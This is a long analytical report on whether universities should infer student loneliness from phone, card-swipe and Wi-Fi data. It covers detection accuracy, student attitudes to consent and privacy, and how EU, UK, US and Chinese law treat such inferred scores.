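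### Whether detection improves on offering help to everyone

Feedback can also tell people something useful. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* reports a pilot randomised trial of the Anxiety Meter with autistic children. During stressful laboratory tasks, children who used the device were more likely than the control group to start calming themselves, and their heart rates rose less. These children often have difficulty recognising their own anxiety, so the device gives them information they might otherwise lack. Some students may likewise fail to notice that they have been withdrawing from people, but time at home is a much less direct sign of loneliness than heart rate is of anxiety.

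A "just-in-time adaptive intervention" is a system that adjusts when and how it offers support to the user's current situation. Wang and colleagues' PULSE study of cancer survivors cites a meta-analysis that found small average benefits for mental health. Results varied widely between studies, many of which had a risk of bias.

Wang's team also tried to predict whether 50 survivors wanted to change how they were feeling at particular moments. A language model that could search their phone data reached a balanced accuracy of 0.651, which rose to 0.743 when it also had a diary entry from the same moment. The team notes that even an accurate prediction does not show that acting on it helps anyone.

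In its pilot trial, Nod may have helped only the vulnerable students. If a larger trial confirms this, it would be a reason to identify vulnerable students, though a short questionnaire could do that without sensors. Neither this trial nor the Anxiety Meter trial tested whether using passive data to find and help lonely people works better than offering everyone the same help.

The table roughly estimates what detection could add, again assuming a university of 10,000 students, 1,000 of them lonely. The two detection rows use the accuracy of the Doryab model in its original study and the best result for predicting depression in an unseen year of GLOBEM.

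| Who receives an offer | Offers made | Lonely students reached |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Students flagged with the original accuracy | 2,272 | 769 |
| Students flagged with unseen-year accuracy | 4,624 | 547 |
| The same number chosen at random | 4,624 | 462 |

If the help is an hour with a counsellor, the university could use detection at the original accuracy to save more than 7,700 appointments, but it would miss 231 lonely students. That could be a reasonable trade-off when there are too few counsellors. If the help is an invitation to a weekly dinner, the university can send it to everyone for almost nothing, and no student has to wonder why she received it. At the accuracy from the unseen year, detection would reach only 85 more lonely students than a lottery would.

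A trial could directly measure the value of detecting loneliness. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers* describes a useful design. At each opportunity, an app had a 50% chance of sending workers feedback on their sleep, so the researchers could compare how the same person slept with and without it. They also tested whether the feedback had a larger effect on workers with unstable sleep.

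A loneliness app could similarly randomize whether it sends an invitation, both when its model flags a student and when it does not. If the invitations help equally in both cases, the model adds nothing. A simpler trial would send one group of students invitations timed by the sensors and another group the same number at random times. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 standard deviations between the groups, it would need about 700 students in each, more than either of Evergreen's planned trials will have in total.

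## What students say about consent and privacy

A trial with 700 students in each group would need 1,400 people willing to let an app track them. In *Student Perspectives on Digital Phenotyping*, Rooksby, Morrison and Murray-Rust (2019) used focus groups, prototypes and interviews to study how students feel about digital phenotyping, which means inferring someone's health from the data their devices collect. They asked about mental health in general, not loneliness. The students liked the idea of mental health technology, but the researchers concluded that designers still had to solve problems on several levels before students would accept this kind of monitoring.

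### Steps, locations and messages

What students are willing to share depends heavily on the type of data. *University students' opinions towards mobile sensing data collection* (Cooper, Scarf and Conner, 2023) reports on five focus groups with 21 students at the University of Otago in New Zealand, 18 of them women. The researchers asked them about joining an imaginary study that would predict depression from phone data. Several students were happy to share exercise and sleep data. Many found location tracking "creepy", and everyone disliked the idea of an app that tracked their messages. One student who would share her sleep and fitness data thought recording which apps she used would be a breach of privacy.

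This is a problem for anyone building a loneliness detector, because screen use and location are among the most useful data. In the Irvine study, the ring, which mainly tracked sleep, predicted loneliness far less accurately than the phone.

American adults have similar preferences, according to *Acceptability of Active and Passive Data Collection Methods for Mobile Health Research*. They were most willing to wear activity trackers, heart rate monitors and air quality sensors. Real-time location sensors were among the least popular options. They were also very willing to answer daily surveys about stress, mood and emotions. That weakens the argument for sensing as a way to spare people from surveys, although agreeing to daily surveys is easier than continuing to answer them, as the Dartmouth students found.

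Students also care who receives their data. In *Towards an AI Buddy for every University Student?* (2026), a survey about an AI study companion, 91.4% of students wanted access to their data to remain with them. They were fairly willing to share data that would help their studies or careers, but more cautious about sharing personal information or giving data to outside organisations. Some of the Otago students would have joined a study run by their university but not one run by a technology company. Others trusted large companies to keep data more secure. One preferred a large company because she might run into a university researcher in town after telling them something personal.

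Students seem to dislike systems that make predictions about them. *A decade later*, a study presented in April 2026, showed 369 participants videos of three learning analytics systems, which analyse student data to support learning. One system described students' progress, one predicted it and one recommended what to do. Participants liked the predictive system least. They were generally reluctant to share personal data, especially for detecting emotions or tracking their gaze. A loneliness detector would both make predictions and detect an emotion.

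Sharing data for research is more popular. *Exploring the Views of Young People* surveyed young people, including some with a history of self-harm, about sharing mental health data. Of 1,765 respondents, 68% strongly agreed that such data should be used to understand mental illness better, and 77% strongly agreed that they should have the right to opt out. About 11% strongly agreed that they would be less likely to use National Health Service mental health care if they knew researchers would receive their data. If some students felt the same about campus counselling, a system that used counselling records could discourage some of the people it was meant to help from seeking counselling.

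### Saying yes and signing up

Northumbria University in England asked its students for actual consent, whereas the Otago students were discussing a hypothetical study. According to *Mental health analytics* (2021), a case study from the higher education regulator, the Office for Students, 28,379 students could agree during online enrolment to educational analytics, which the university uses to identify students who may drop out. They could separately agree to mental health analytics, in which the university would combine its data on them, estimate how likely they were to have mental health difficulties and send them tailored messages.

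Eighty per cent of students agreed to educational analytics and 61% to mental health analytics. So at least 19%, or about 5,400 students, accepted the first but not the second. The 61% is high given how uneasy students in focus groups have been, but these students could agree in a moment during a process they had to complete anyway. When the university emailed them a five-item wellbeing questionnaire later in the year, 12% completed it each time.

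Consent to educational analytics started at about 60% and rose over several years. The Office for Students case study suggests that it rose because returning students had found the messages beneficial, but students may also have become used to ticking the consent box.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Disparities in Students' Propensity to Consent to Learning Analytics*, emailed 4,000 students at the University of Michigan a hypothetical question about whether they would agree to learning analytics. Only 272 students answered. The 197 who said yes were 72% of those who answered and 5% of those asked. A university that wants to claim student support should give both percentages.

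### Informed consent

Consent should be informed, but many students do not know what their university does with the data it already has. Freccero, Onwunle and colleagues, in *Students' Perceptions of Learning Analytics for Mental Health Support* (2025), interviewed 15 science and engineering students in London. All were generally unaware of learning analytics at first, but supported using it for mental health once the interviewer had explained it. Some still doubted that study habits are a good guide to how a student feels. One said that some people stop studying when they struggle, while others immerse themselves in work.

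This support is fragile because it came from interviews lasting 19 to 34 minutes, and the researcher who conducted them acknowledges that participants may have known about her mental health advocacy. A few students also said that people usually consent without really understanding, because the details are in long documents that hardly anyone reads.

A shorter consent document would not be enough if it only listed sensors. A student who agrees to share her screen time and app use may not foresee that software will turn them into a loneliness score, or that app use can include time spent on dating apps, which Wu and colleagues used as a feature. In *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (2025), an interviewee said that people see very little risk in accelerometer data, although studies have shown that such data can identify a person.

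Researchers often can't say in advance which features will matter, and Doryab and colleagues had tens of thousands to choose from. But researchers always know what they want to predict, so a consent form can state that the app will estimate how lonely the student is and specify who will see the result. Doryab and colleagues did tell participants the purpose of their study. A student deciding whether to consent to a working system would also need to know how often it is wrong, which a university can't tell her until it has tested the system on its own students.

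### Free consent

Refusing a university's request for data feels different from refusing an app developer's and losing the app, because the university grades a student's work and may also provide her room and scholarship. A research brief published by the Future of Privacy Forum (2022) describes the difference in power between students and institutions as "immense". Some students whom Freccero and colleagues interviewed worried that data showing low engagement could lower their grades.

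Students can feel pressure even when nobody threatens them. Many of those surveyed about the AI study companion were unsure of its benefits, but a substantial share said they would use it anyway to avoid falling behind their peers. Others are resigned to having their data shared. One Otago student said she couldn't be bothered to work out which apps shared her information, since other apps were probably doing it without her knowledge.

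The Otago students overwhelmingly said that payment would make them more likely to take part, and one suggested $5 a day, or $560 over a sixteen-week semester. Paying volunteers for their time is reasonable, and a study that paid nothing would attract mainly people who could afford to take part. But a student who is behind on her rent may accept location tracking that she would otherwise refuse. Cooper and colleagues note that students also often take part in research for course credit, so universities should offer another way to earn it.

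At Northumbria, 39% of students did not agree to mental health analytics and still enrolled, which is somewhat reassuring. But students can refuse freely only if they don't lose anything they would otherwise have had. If a counselling service gave priority to students the app had flagged, those who declined the app would wait longer, and the next year's students would have a strong reason to agree.

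### Consent to a specific use

Jisc's *Code of practice for wellbeing and mental health analytics*, written for British universities, warns that institutions may have collected some data for very different purposes and that students may not expect them to be reused. Records of a student tapping her card to open a door or buy lunch are one example. Northumbria's separate question about mental health was therefore an improvement on a general permission. But the Office for Students case study lists unpaid fees and not leaving one's accommodation as examples of warning signs, and a student who agreed to the use of data "from across the university" may not have thought of either.

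*Exploring Student Expectations and Confidence in Learning Analytics* (2026) used a questionnaire with separate questions about consent to the use of identifiable data, to analysis by outside companies and to any later change of purpose. The question about change of purpose is especially important here because a university that has permission to predict who will drop out already holds most of the features it needs to predict loneliness. It only has to replace the labels and retrain the model. This requires no new data from students, so a university that asks for consent only when it collects data will never ask them about loneliness. To get their consent, it would have to ask again for each new thing it wanted to infer. The university may have a legal basis other than consent for some uses, but students would still not expect them.

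### Withdrawing consent

Students who change their minds about taking part may be too late to withdraw. Even in the interviews by Freccero and colleagues, participants could withdraw only until the analysis began. This rule is common and sensible for a study, since researchers cannot keep redoing their results, but it suits a permanent monitoring system less well because the analysis never ends.

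If a student withdraws after a model has been trained on her data, deleting her records does not change the model's weights. To remove her influence, the developer has to retrain the model without her data. This is easy with a small dataset, and Doryab and colleagues did it for each student as part of their testing. It is much harder if the developer has already sent copies of the model to other universities, or has deleted the rest of the training data to protect privacy.

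Retraining the model on other students' data also doesn't remove Ruth's score, because the model can still label her as long as it receives her data. The university has to stop giving the model her data and delete the labels it has stored. Ruth can uninstall an app herself, but she needs her card to get into her hall. And if an adviser has already read that she is probably lonely, deleting the label won't make him forget it. The best protection is to let people see the score only after she has agreed to show it to them.

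### People who signed nothing

A student's consent covers only that student, but these studies also collect data about other people. In the study by Doryab and colleagues, each phone could record the addresses of nearby Bluetooth devices up to about 16,000 times over the semester. Call and text logs recorded contact with other people. Participants also gave the researchers the phone numbers of the relatives and friends they contacted most, and software classified the sound around each phone as silence, voice, noise or unknown. Wu and colleagues counted how many different people each student exchanged messages with and how much contact the student had with the most frequent of them.

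Amina, the commuter who refused to take part, could therefore appear in the data whenever she sat next to Ruth in a lecture. If several of her classmates had joined, someone could combine their logs to work out much of her day on campus and who she spent it with. Nobody would ask for her consent to this, and she might never learn that it was happening.

An app that records Ruth's encounters with Amina is more intrusive than a diary, in which Ruth could write about Amina without being expected to ask permission. A diary stays with its author, while the app sends records of thousands of encounters to a server where software can search and combine them. Researchers can reduce the intrusion by storing only the number of devices nearby, but this reveals less about Ruth's friendships, and the Texas model had to recognise familiar devices to do much better than guessing.

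### Who is missing from the data

Students who decline or drop out affect the model as well as the size of the sample. Lonelier students seem to be underrepresented among those classified by Doryab and colleagues' best model. The loneliest may also be among the 28 who enrolled but did not complete all the questionnaires, or among those who never replied to the advertisement, but nobody has a full set of scores for either group.

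Northumbria's results suggest that distress does not always make students stop answering. At enrolment, 56% of students completed the wellbeing questionnaire, and 6% of those, about 950 students, had very low scores. Later, 29% of those who answered had very low scores. If that figure applies to a single round with a 12% response, that is about 990 students, nearly the same number from about a fifth as many answers. Wellbeing may have worsened during a pandemic year, or contented students may have stopped answering while unhappy ones continued. However, the questionnaire measures general wellbeing rather than loneliness, and lonely students may have more reason to hide how they feel.

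The groups missing from the data differ between universities. Li and colleagues emailed students at Michigan, and 4.1% of the Black students and 8.8% of the white students answered. Among those who answered, the groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed. Black students in the follow-up survey reported less trust in the university. At Northumbria, Black students were the ethnic group most likely to agree to mental health analytics but the least likely to complete the questionnaire. Northumbria would therefore have plenty of data on their behaviour but relatively few of the answers it needs to check its predictions about them.

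Refusals also limit how many students a system can help. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 students are lonely and 61% of all students consent, as at Northumbria. If lonely students consent as often as everyone else, a model with the recall from the original Doryab study would identify 469 of the 1,000. If only 40% of lonely students consent, it would identify 308. A university could not distinguish these two situations from its overall consent rate, which would be 61% in both.

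### Opt-in, opt-out and other designs

The default determines whether a university can use data from students who don't answer. Li and colleagues sent half of their students a question about opting in and the other half a question about opting out. The last column of the table shows how many students' data a university could have used if it had treated their answers as binding.

| Wording | Emailed | Agreed | Refused | No answer | Data available |
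|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 2,000 | 101 | 28 | 1,871 | 101 (5%) |
| Opt-out | 2,000 | 96 | 47 | 1,857 | 1,953 (98%) |

Opt-out consent nearly eliminates missing data, but it presumes the agreement of 1,857 people who may never have opened an email. Opt-in consent respects students by not presuming they agree, but it leaves too few of them to build a good model. Northumbria avoided the worst of both problems by asking during enrolment, when students had to look at the form.

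The wording may also have mattered. Among those who answered, 78% agreed under the opt-in wording and 67% under the opt-out wording. Li and colleagues report that this difference was not significant (p = 0.39), but their counts give a p-value of about 0.04, so they may have misplaced a decimal point. Confusion could explain some of the gap. One student clicked "yes" thinking it meant opting in, when it meant opting out.

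Processing data on the student's own phone would suit the 91.4% who want to keep access to themselves. The phone could calculate a score, show it only to the student and send nothing to the university. This would largely remove the fear that a tutor might see the score, and make withdrawal easier because she could delete everything herself. It wouldn't make the score more accurate, and her phone would still detect Amina's phone. Developers would still need some students to share their data and questionnaire answers to train the model and check its errors. Processing data on the phone also can't help with card swipes and Wi-Fi logs, which the university already holds.

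With aggregate-only reporting, a university would see only averages, such as one for each hall. No adviser could call a student because of her score, though a hall could still get a reputation for being lonely. Averages can also reveal a student's score when that student withdraws. Suppose the average estimated score in a hall of 20 students is 40, and it drops to 39 after one of them withdraws. If nobody else's score has changed, the total has fallen from 800 to 741, so the student who withdrew had a score of 59. The university could prevent this by publishing averages only for large groups and updating them rarely, but that would make them less useful for noticing a sudden problem in one hall.

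A university can also ask students how they are instead of inferring it from their data. TASO (2026), a British centre that evaluates support for students, suggests that universities consider measuring wellbeing at enrolment, when most students are likely to answer, and immediately directing those with low scores to support. At Northumbria, more students referred themselves to support services after the university asked how they were and included a link. An enrolment questionnaire would miss students who become lonely later, and the 12% response to later emails shows that it is hard to ask again. But students who answer a questionnaire know what they have told the university, and their answers don't include data about their friends' phones.

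## What the law says about inferred loneliness

Rules about emotions, health data and student records determine whether a university may compute a loneliness score from card swipes, Wi-Fi logs or a phone app. None of the main laws that could apply mentions loneliness, and courts have settled few of the relevant questions.

### The EU's ban on inferring emotions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies even if a university's students consent.

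The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data from technical processing that relate to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. Under the guidelines, heartbeats, gait and the way someone types count as biometric data, but what they write does not. The guidelines describe behavioural biometrics as distinctive movements, gestures and motor skills. A record that a student paid for lunch at 12:40 does not fit that description.

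| Data a university uses to infer loneliness | Biometric under the guidelines? | Position under the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate from a wristband | Yes | Prohibited |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | Prohibited |
| Daily step counts | Arguable | Unclear |
| Screen time and phone unlocks | Probably not | Probably outside it |
| Card swipes and Wi-Fi logs | Almost certainly not | Outside it |

A single feature can determine whether the ban applies. Wu's end-of-semester model, for example, included the delay between a student's keystrokes. If a European university adopted that model, this feature could bring it under the ban, and the ban would probably no longer apply if the university removed the feature.

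This limit is odd, because a recital (an explanatory statement at the start of the Act) justifies the ban partly by the limited reliability and generalisability of emotion recognition. Those doubts apply at least as strongly to inferences from card swipes. The limit does have a practical advantage, because without it the ban might cover software that picks out emails from distressed students for a student support office.

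A court could reject the Commission's reading. The ban does not contain the word "biometric", which the Commission took from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. The Commission also acknowledges that its guidelines are non-binding (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

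The ban could also be narrower than the Commission thinks. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm someone's unique identification. Another recital links the AI Act's definition to that one. If a court required unique identification, an average heart rate might no longer count. Ordinary phone records might come closer to meeting that requirement than one would expect, since a single day of GLOBEM data was often enough to pick out the person it came from, but a lawyer would still have to show that the records are biometric in the first place.

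### Is loneliness an emotion?

The Act's list of emotions includes sadness, shame and satisfaction but not loneliness. The list is only illustrative, and the Commission wants a wide interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum says it is unclear whether the ban covers moods as well as emotions. This matters because a high score on the UCLA Loneliness Scale may reflect a lasting state rather than a passing emotion.

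Loneliness probably counts as an emotion. The guidelines give detecting depression in educational institutions as an example of a prohibited use, and depression is further from an ordinary emotion than loneliness is. They also treat emotion recognition used to assess students' wellbeing as prohibited, so renaming the score "social wellbeing" would not avoid the prohibition. A system that only estimated how many people a student met would be easier to defend as lawful, because social isolation is not a feeling.

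The medical exception is narrow too. It covers therapeutic uses of medical devices with a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets EU requirements, but not general monitoring of wellbeing. A European university could hardly rely on it to use a non-therapeutic app like Evergreen to infer loneliness from heart rate. Making the app optional might not help either. The guidelines allow a language-learning app that recognises emotions to be used outside an educational institution, but they don't allow an institution to require its students to use one. They are less clear about an app that a university runs but students can choose whether to use.

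The ban would not apply if Ruth bought a smartwatch herself and it displayed a message saying she seemed lonely. But the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a watch that infers mood from heart rate as high-risk, even if only its wearer sees the result. The Act therefore still applies if the score stays on the student's own device, although keeping it there improves her privacy.

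Researchers have more freedom because the amended AI Act, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A project like the Dutch smartwatch study could go ahead, but the exemption would probably end once a counselling service began using the predictions routinely. The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if their system's output is used inside it, so an American college might have to comply if its students took an app that predicts loneliness to Paris for a term.

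### The high-risk list

High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet requirements, including ones on accuracy, risk management and human oversight. The list of high-risk systems has four entries for education: deciding on admission, evaluating learning, assessing what level of education someone should receive, and detecting prohibited behaviour during tests. The list is exhaustive, and a score that a university uses only to offer support fits none of the four entries. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives a similar example of a system outside the list, one that monitors students in cafeterias and hallways and alerts staff to bullying.

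Whether the system is high-risk depends on its purpose. The same page lists automated decisions on scholarship eligibility as high-risk because they affect who can study. If a university intended its loneliness score for such decisions, the kind of misuse the Tongji researchers feared, the system would be high-risk even if an adviser approved each result.

These requirements do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them for education and the other listed uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It did not postpone the ban on inferring emotions.

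The Act also bans some social scoring, whether or not it uses biometric data, so even a card-based score can be illegal. The ban covers scores based on social behaviour or inferred personal characteristics if they lead to unfavourable treatment in an unrelated context or out of proportion to the behaviour. In one of the Commission's examples, an authority uses students' internet connections and family status to look for fraud in housing grants. Refusing a student a room because her lunch purchases suggest loneliness could well fall under this ban, though inviting her to a dinner would not.

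### Whether the score is health data

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers all personal data, so the source of a loneliness score matters less. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which the Hungarian regulator ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recorded calls. The regulator did not class the voice data as biometric.

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include data on health, religion and sexual orientation. Health data include any information about a person's mental health that reveals her health status. The Court of Justice has repeatedly extended the special categories to information that can be inferred from ordinary records, so even card swipes could count as health data.

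The leading case, the CJEU's *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (C-184/20, 2022), concerned declarations of interests that Lithuania published online. Van Bael & Bellis' *CJEU Adopts Broad Interpretation of Special Personal Data* explains that publishing a partner's name amounted to processing special-category data because the name can reveal someone's sexual orientation. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the Court added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even when the medicines are only probably for the customer.

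After these rulings, a university could not argue that its score is too inaccurate to be health data, but it could still argue that loneliness is not a health condition. This is a serious argument, since loneliness is not a diagnosis and many lonely people are well. If everything that predicts illness were health data, a record of someone's income might be too. But a university that computes the score to prevent depression and sends it to a counselling service is using it as information about mental health. A court would probably treat it that way, though none of the three cases involved a psychological score.

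Canteen records may raise the same problem by revealing a student's religion, for example if he stops buying lunch every Ramadan. Under the Court's approach, they could be special-category data even if the university has no interest in what he believes.

### Grounds, purposes and decisions

A university needs a legal ground for computing the score, and a second one if the score is health data, as Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* explains. Consent is one of six ordinary grounds, but a public university would more often rely on its public task, which needs a basis in law. It cannot use the flexible ground of "legitimate interests" for its public tasks.

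Explicit consent is the obvious second ground for processing health data. The alternatives include care by professionals bound to secrecy and a substantial public interest recognised in law. A counselling service might be able to rely on the care ground for its own patients, but this would be hard to justify for 10,000 students who have never asked for care. An app must also comply with the ePrivacy Directive, which generally requires consent before anyone reads data from a person's device, unless the reading is strictly necessary for a service that person has requested.

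The GDPR also restricts new uses of old data. Unless a university has consent or a specific law permits the new use, it has to check whether the new purpose is compatible with the original one, considering the link between them, the sensitivity of the data and the consequences for students. Card swipes collected to open doors have little to do with estimating how a student feels about her friends. Research gets more favourable treatment, so a university might lawfully use old swipe records in a study with proper safeguards and still have no right to use the resulting model on its students.

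Another rule restricts decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly significant effects. Having an adviser make the final decision may not be enough for a university to avoid this rule. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), the Court held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision when a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's loneliness score could be one if staff nearly always followed it. Losing a scholarship or a place in the counselling queue is probably a significant effect, but a friendly phone call probably isn't.

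### The United Kingdom

The UK kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but its regulator, the ICO, treats inferences slightly differently from the EU's Court. According to the ICO's *When can we use special category data in our ADM?* (ADM means automated decision-making), an inference can count as special-category data if an organisation intends to make it or treats someone differently because of it, regardless of how confident the organisation is in the inference. The EU's Court does not require intention for an inference to count.

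The two approaches give the same result for a system designed to detect loneliness, but they differ over a student whose canteen records might suggest that he is fasting. In the UK, those records would probably not count as data about religion unless the university tried to infer his religion from them or acted on such an inference.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the rules on automated decisions, and its data protection provisions are now all in force, according to the ICO's *Special category data*. Organisations may now make significant decisions entirely by software on most legal grounds, provided they tell the person and let her comment, ask for human intervention and challenge the result. Decisions that use special-category data still face stricter conditions, usually explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Whether loneliness counts as health information therefore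 matters more than before the Act.

One of the UK's public-interest conditions allows organisations to use personal data without consent for confidential counselling and support. It applies only if there is a good reason not to get consent, for example if the organisation cannot reasonably be expected to obtain it. Northumbria asked its students for consent during enrolment, so another university would find it hard to explain why it could not do the same.

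The 2025 Act also created a simpler ground for safeguarding vulnerable people. An adult qualifies only if the organisation has reasonable cause to suspect that she needs care and support, is at risk of harm, and cannot protect herself because of those needs. Because the suspicion has to come first, a university could not use this ground to score everyone to find out who might be vulnerable.

### The United States

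The main federal law on student records is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act, or FERPA, which applies to colleges that receive federal education funding. It mainly controls who may see a student's records. It generally does not require a college to get consent before computing a loneliness score from its own card swipes or Wi-Fi logs.

FERPA usually requires consent to disclose identifiable records, but makes an exception for school officials with a "legitimate educational interest". Each college sets its own criteria for who qualifies. An outside company can count as a school official if it does work that college staff would otherwise do, the college directly controls how it uses the records, and it does not use them for other purposes. Sloan's proposed alerts to instructors could therefore be legal if a college decided that supporting students was part of an instructor's job.

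HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, applies mainly to health insurers and to healthcare providers that handle transactions such as billing electronically. A dining service or network office is neither, so HIPAA generally doesn't prevent it from inferring that a student is lonely. HIPAA's privacy rule also excludes both records that FERPA covers and the treatment records of a campus clinic that serves only students.

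Some states have gone further, including Washington, whose My Health My Data Act protects information that identifies a person's physical or mental health status. The Act expressly includes information that algorithms or machine learning infer from non-health data. It could therefore cover a loneliness score from an independent app company, but whether loneliness counts as a "mental health status" is unsettled. If it does, the company would need consent to collect more of this data than the student's requested service requires, and separate consent to share it.

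Washington's law would restrict universities much less. It does not apply to government agencies, so it probably does not cover the state's public universities, and it exempts data that FERPA governs. A student there could have stronger rights against a small app company than against the university that holds years of her card swipes. New Hampshire, Dartmouth's home state, exempts higher education institutions from its general privacy law. Dartmouth's promises about Evergreen matter more than they would in Europe because students have fewer legal rights to rely on if the college changes them.

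### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, after the university in Wuhan had collected the card records that Liu and colleagues describe. The law gives extra protection to sensitive information, which it defines as information that could easily harm a person's dignity or safety if leaked or misused. Its examples include medical health and a person's whereabouts.

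This definition could cover both a loneliness score and the data used to produce it. The score might be sensitive because exposing it could harm a student's dignity, whether or not loneliness is a health condition. The data might also be sensitive, since three months of timed canteen payments and library entries show much of where a student has been. The case would be weaker for a few card swipes, and the law does not specify how detailed a record of someone's movements must be to count as sensitive.

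An organisation that handles sensitive information must have a specific purpose, sufficient necessity and strict safeguards. It must tell people why it needs the information and how its use will affect them. It must also obtain their "separate consent", so a general agreement at enrolment is not enough. A list of lonely students compiled without their knowledge would be difficult to defend under these rules.

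The law also allows organisations to handle personal information without consent when they need it to carry out their legal duties. Lawyers disagree about whether sensitive information still requires separate consent in that case. A public university might argue that looking after students' mental health is one of its legal duties. It would still have to show that it needed canteen records for this purpose, which is hard when it could send students a questionnaire instead. The law has no general exception for research.

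### Correcting a score about a feeling

The GDPR gives people the right to see their data and have errors corrected, but what would count as an error in a loneliness score is unclear. The closest ruling is *Nowak* (2017), about a trainee accountant in Ireland who had failed an exam. The Court of Justice held that his answers and the examiner's comments were his personal data. But he could not use the right of correction to change his wrong answers, because the accuracy of data depends on their purpose, and those answers accurately recorded what he knew on the day.

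Suppose a university has rated Ruth's loneliness "high" but she says she is content. If her file reads "Ruth is lonely", she can ask for a correction, and her own account is the better evidence. But the entry "The model gave a high score on 3 March" is accurate even if the model was wrong about her. A university could therefore make the record harder to challenge just by wording it more carefully, even though an adviser might read both versions the same way.

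Some mistakes are easier to prove, for example if a friend borrowed Ruth's card or the software matched another student's phone to her name. Ruth can also ask to add a statement to an incomplete record. This would at least show an adviser that she disagrees, though the model might give her the same score the following week.

The right to object is probably more useful. If the university relies on its public task, Ruth can object for reasons related to her own situation, and the university must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. She does not have to prove that she is not lonely. If the university relies on her consent, she can withdraw it.

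Ruth may also be entitled to an explanation if the score leads to a significant automated decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court held that a person must receive an intelligible account of how the system used her data, and suggested that this account could include how different data would have changed the result. For a model like Wu's, an honest explanation might be that Ruth's score would have been lower if she had used her phone differently one Friday. That explanation might make it easier for her to challenge the whole system.

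In the UK, the 2025 Act also requires organisations to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days. China's law lets people ask for corrections and additions to their data, and refuse decisions made by software alone that significantly affect them.

Under FERPA, American students can ask to see their education records, and the college has 45 days to comply. If a student believes that a record is inaccurate, misleading or a violation of her privacy, she can ask the college to amend it, and can have a hearing if it refuses. If she loses, she can add a statement that stays with the record. These rights probably cover a stored loneliness score, though perhaps not one that software calculates and immediately discards. The Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that students cannot sue a college for violating FERPA. The law also does not require the college to tell a student that it has calculated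 a score, so she may never know to ask for it.
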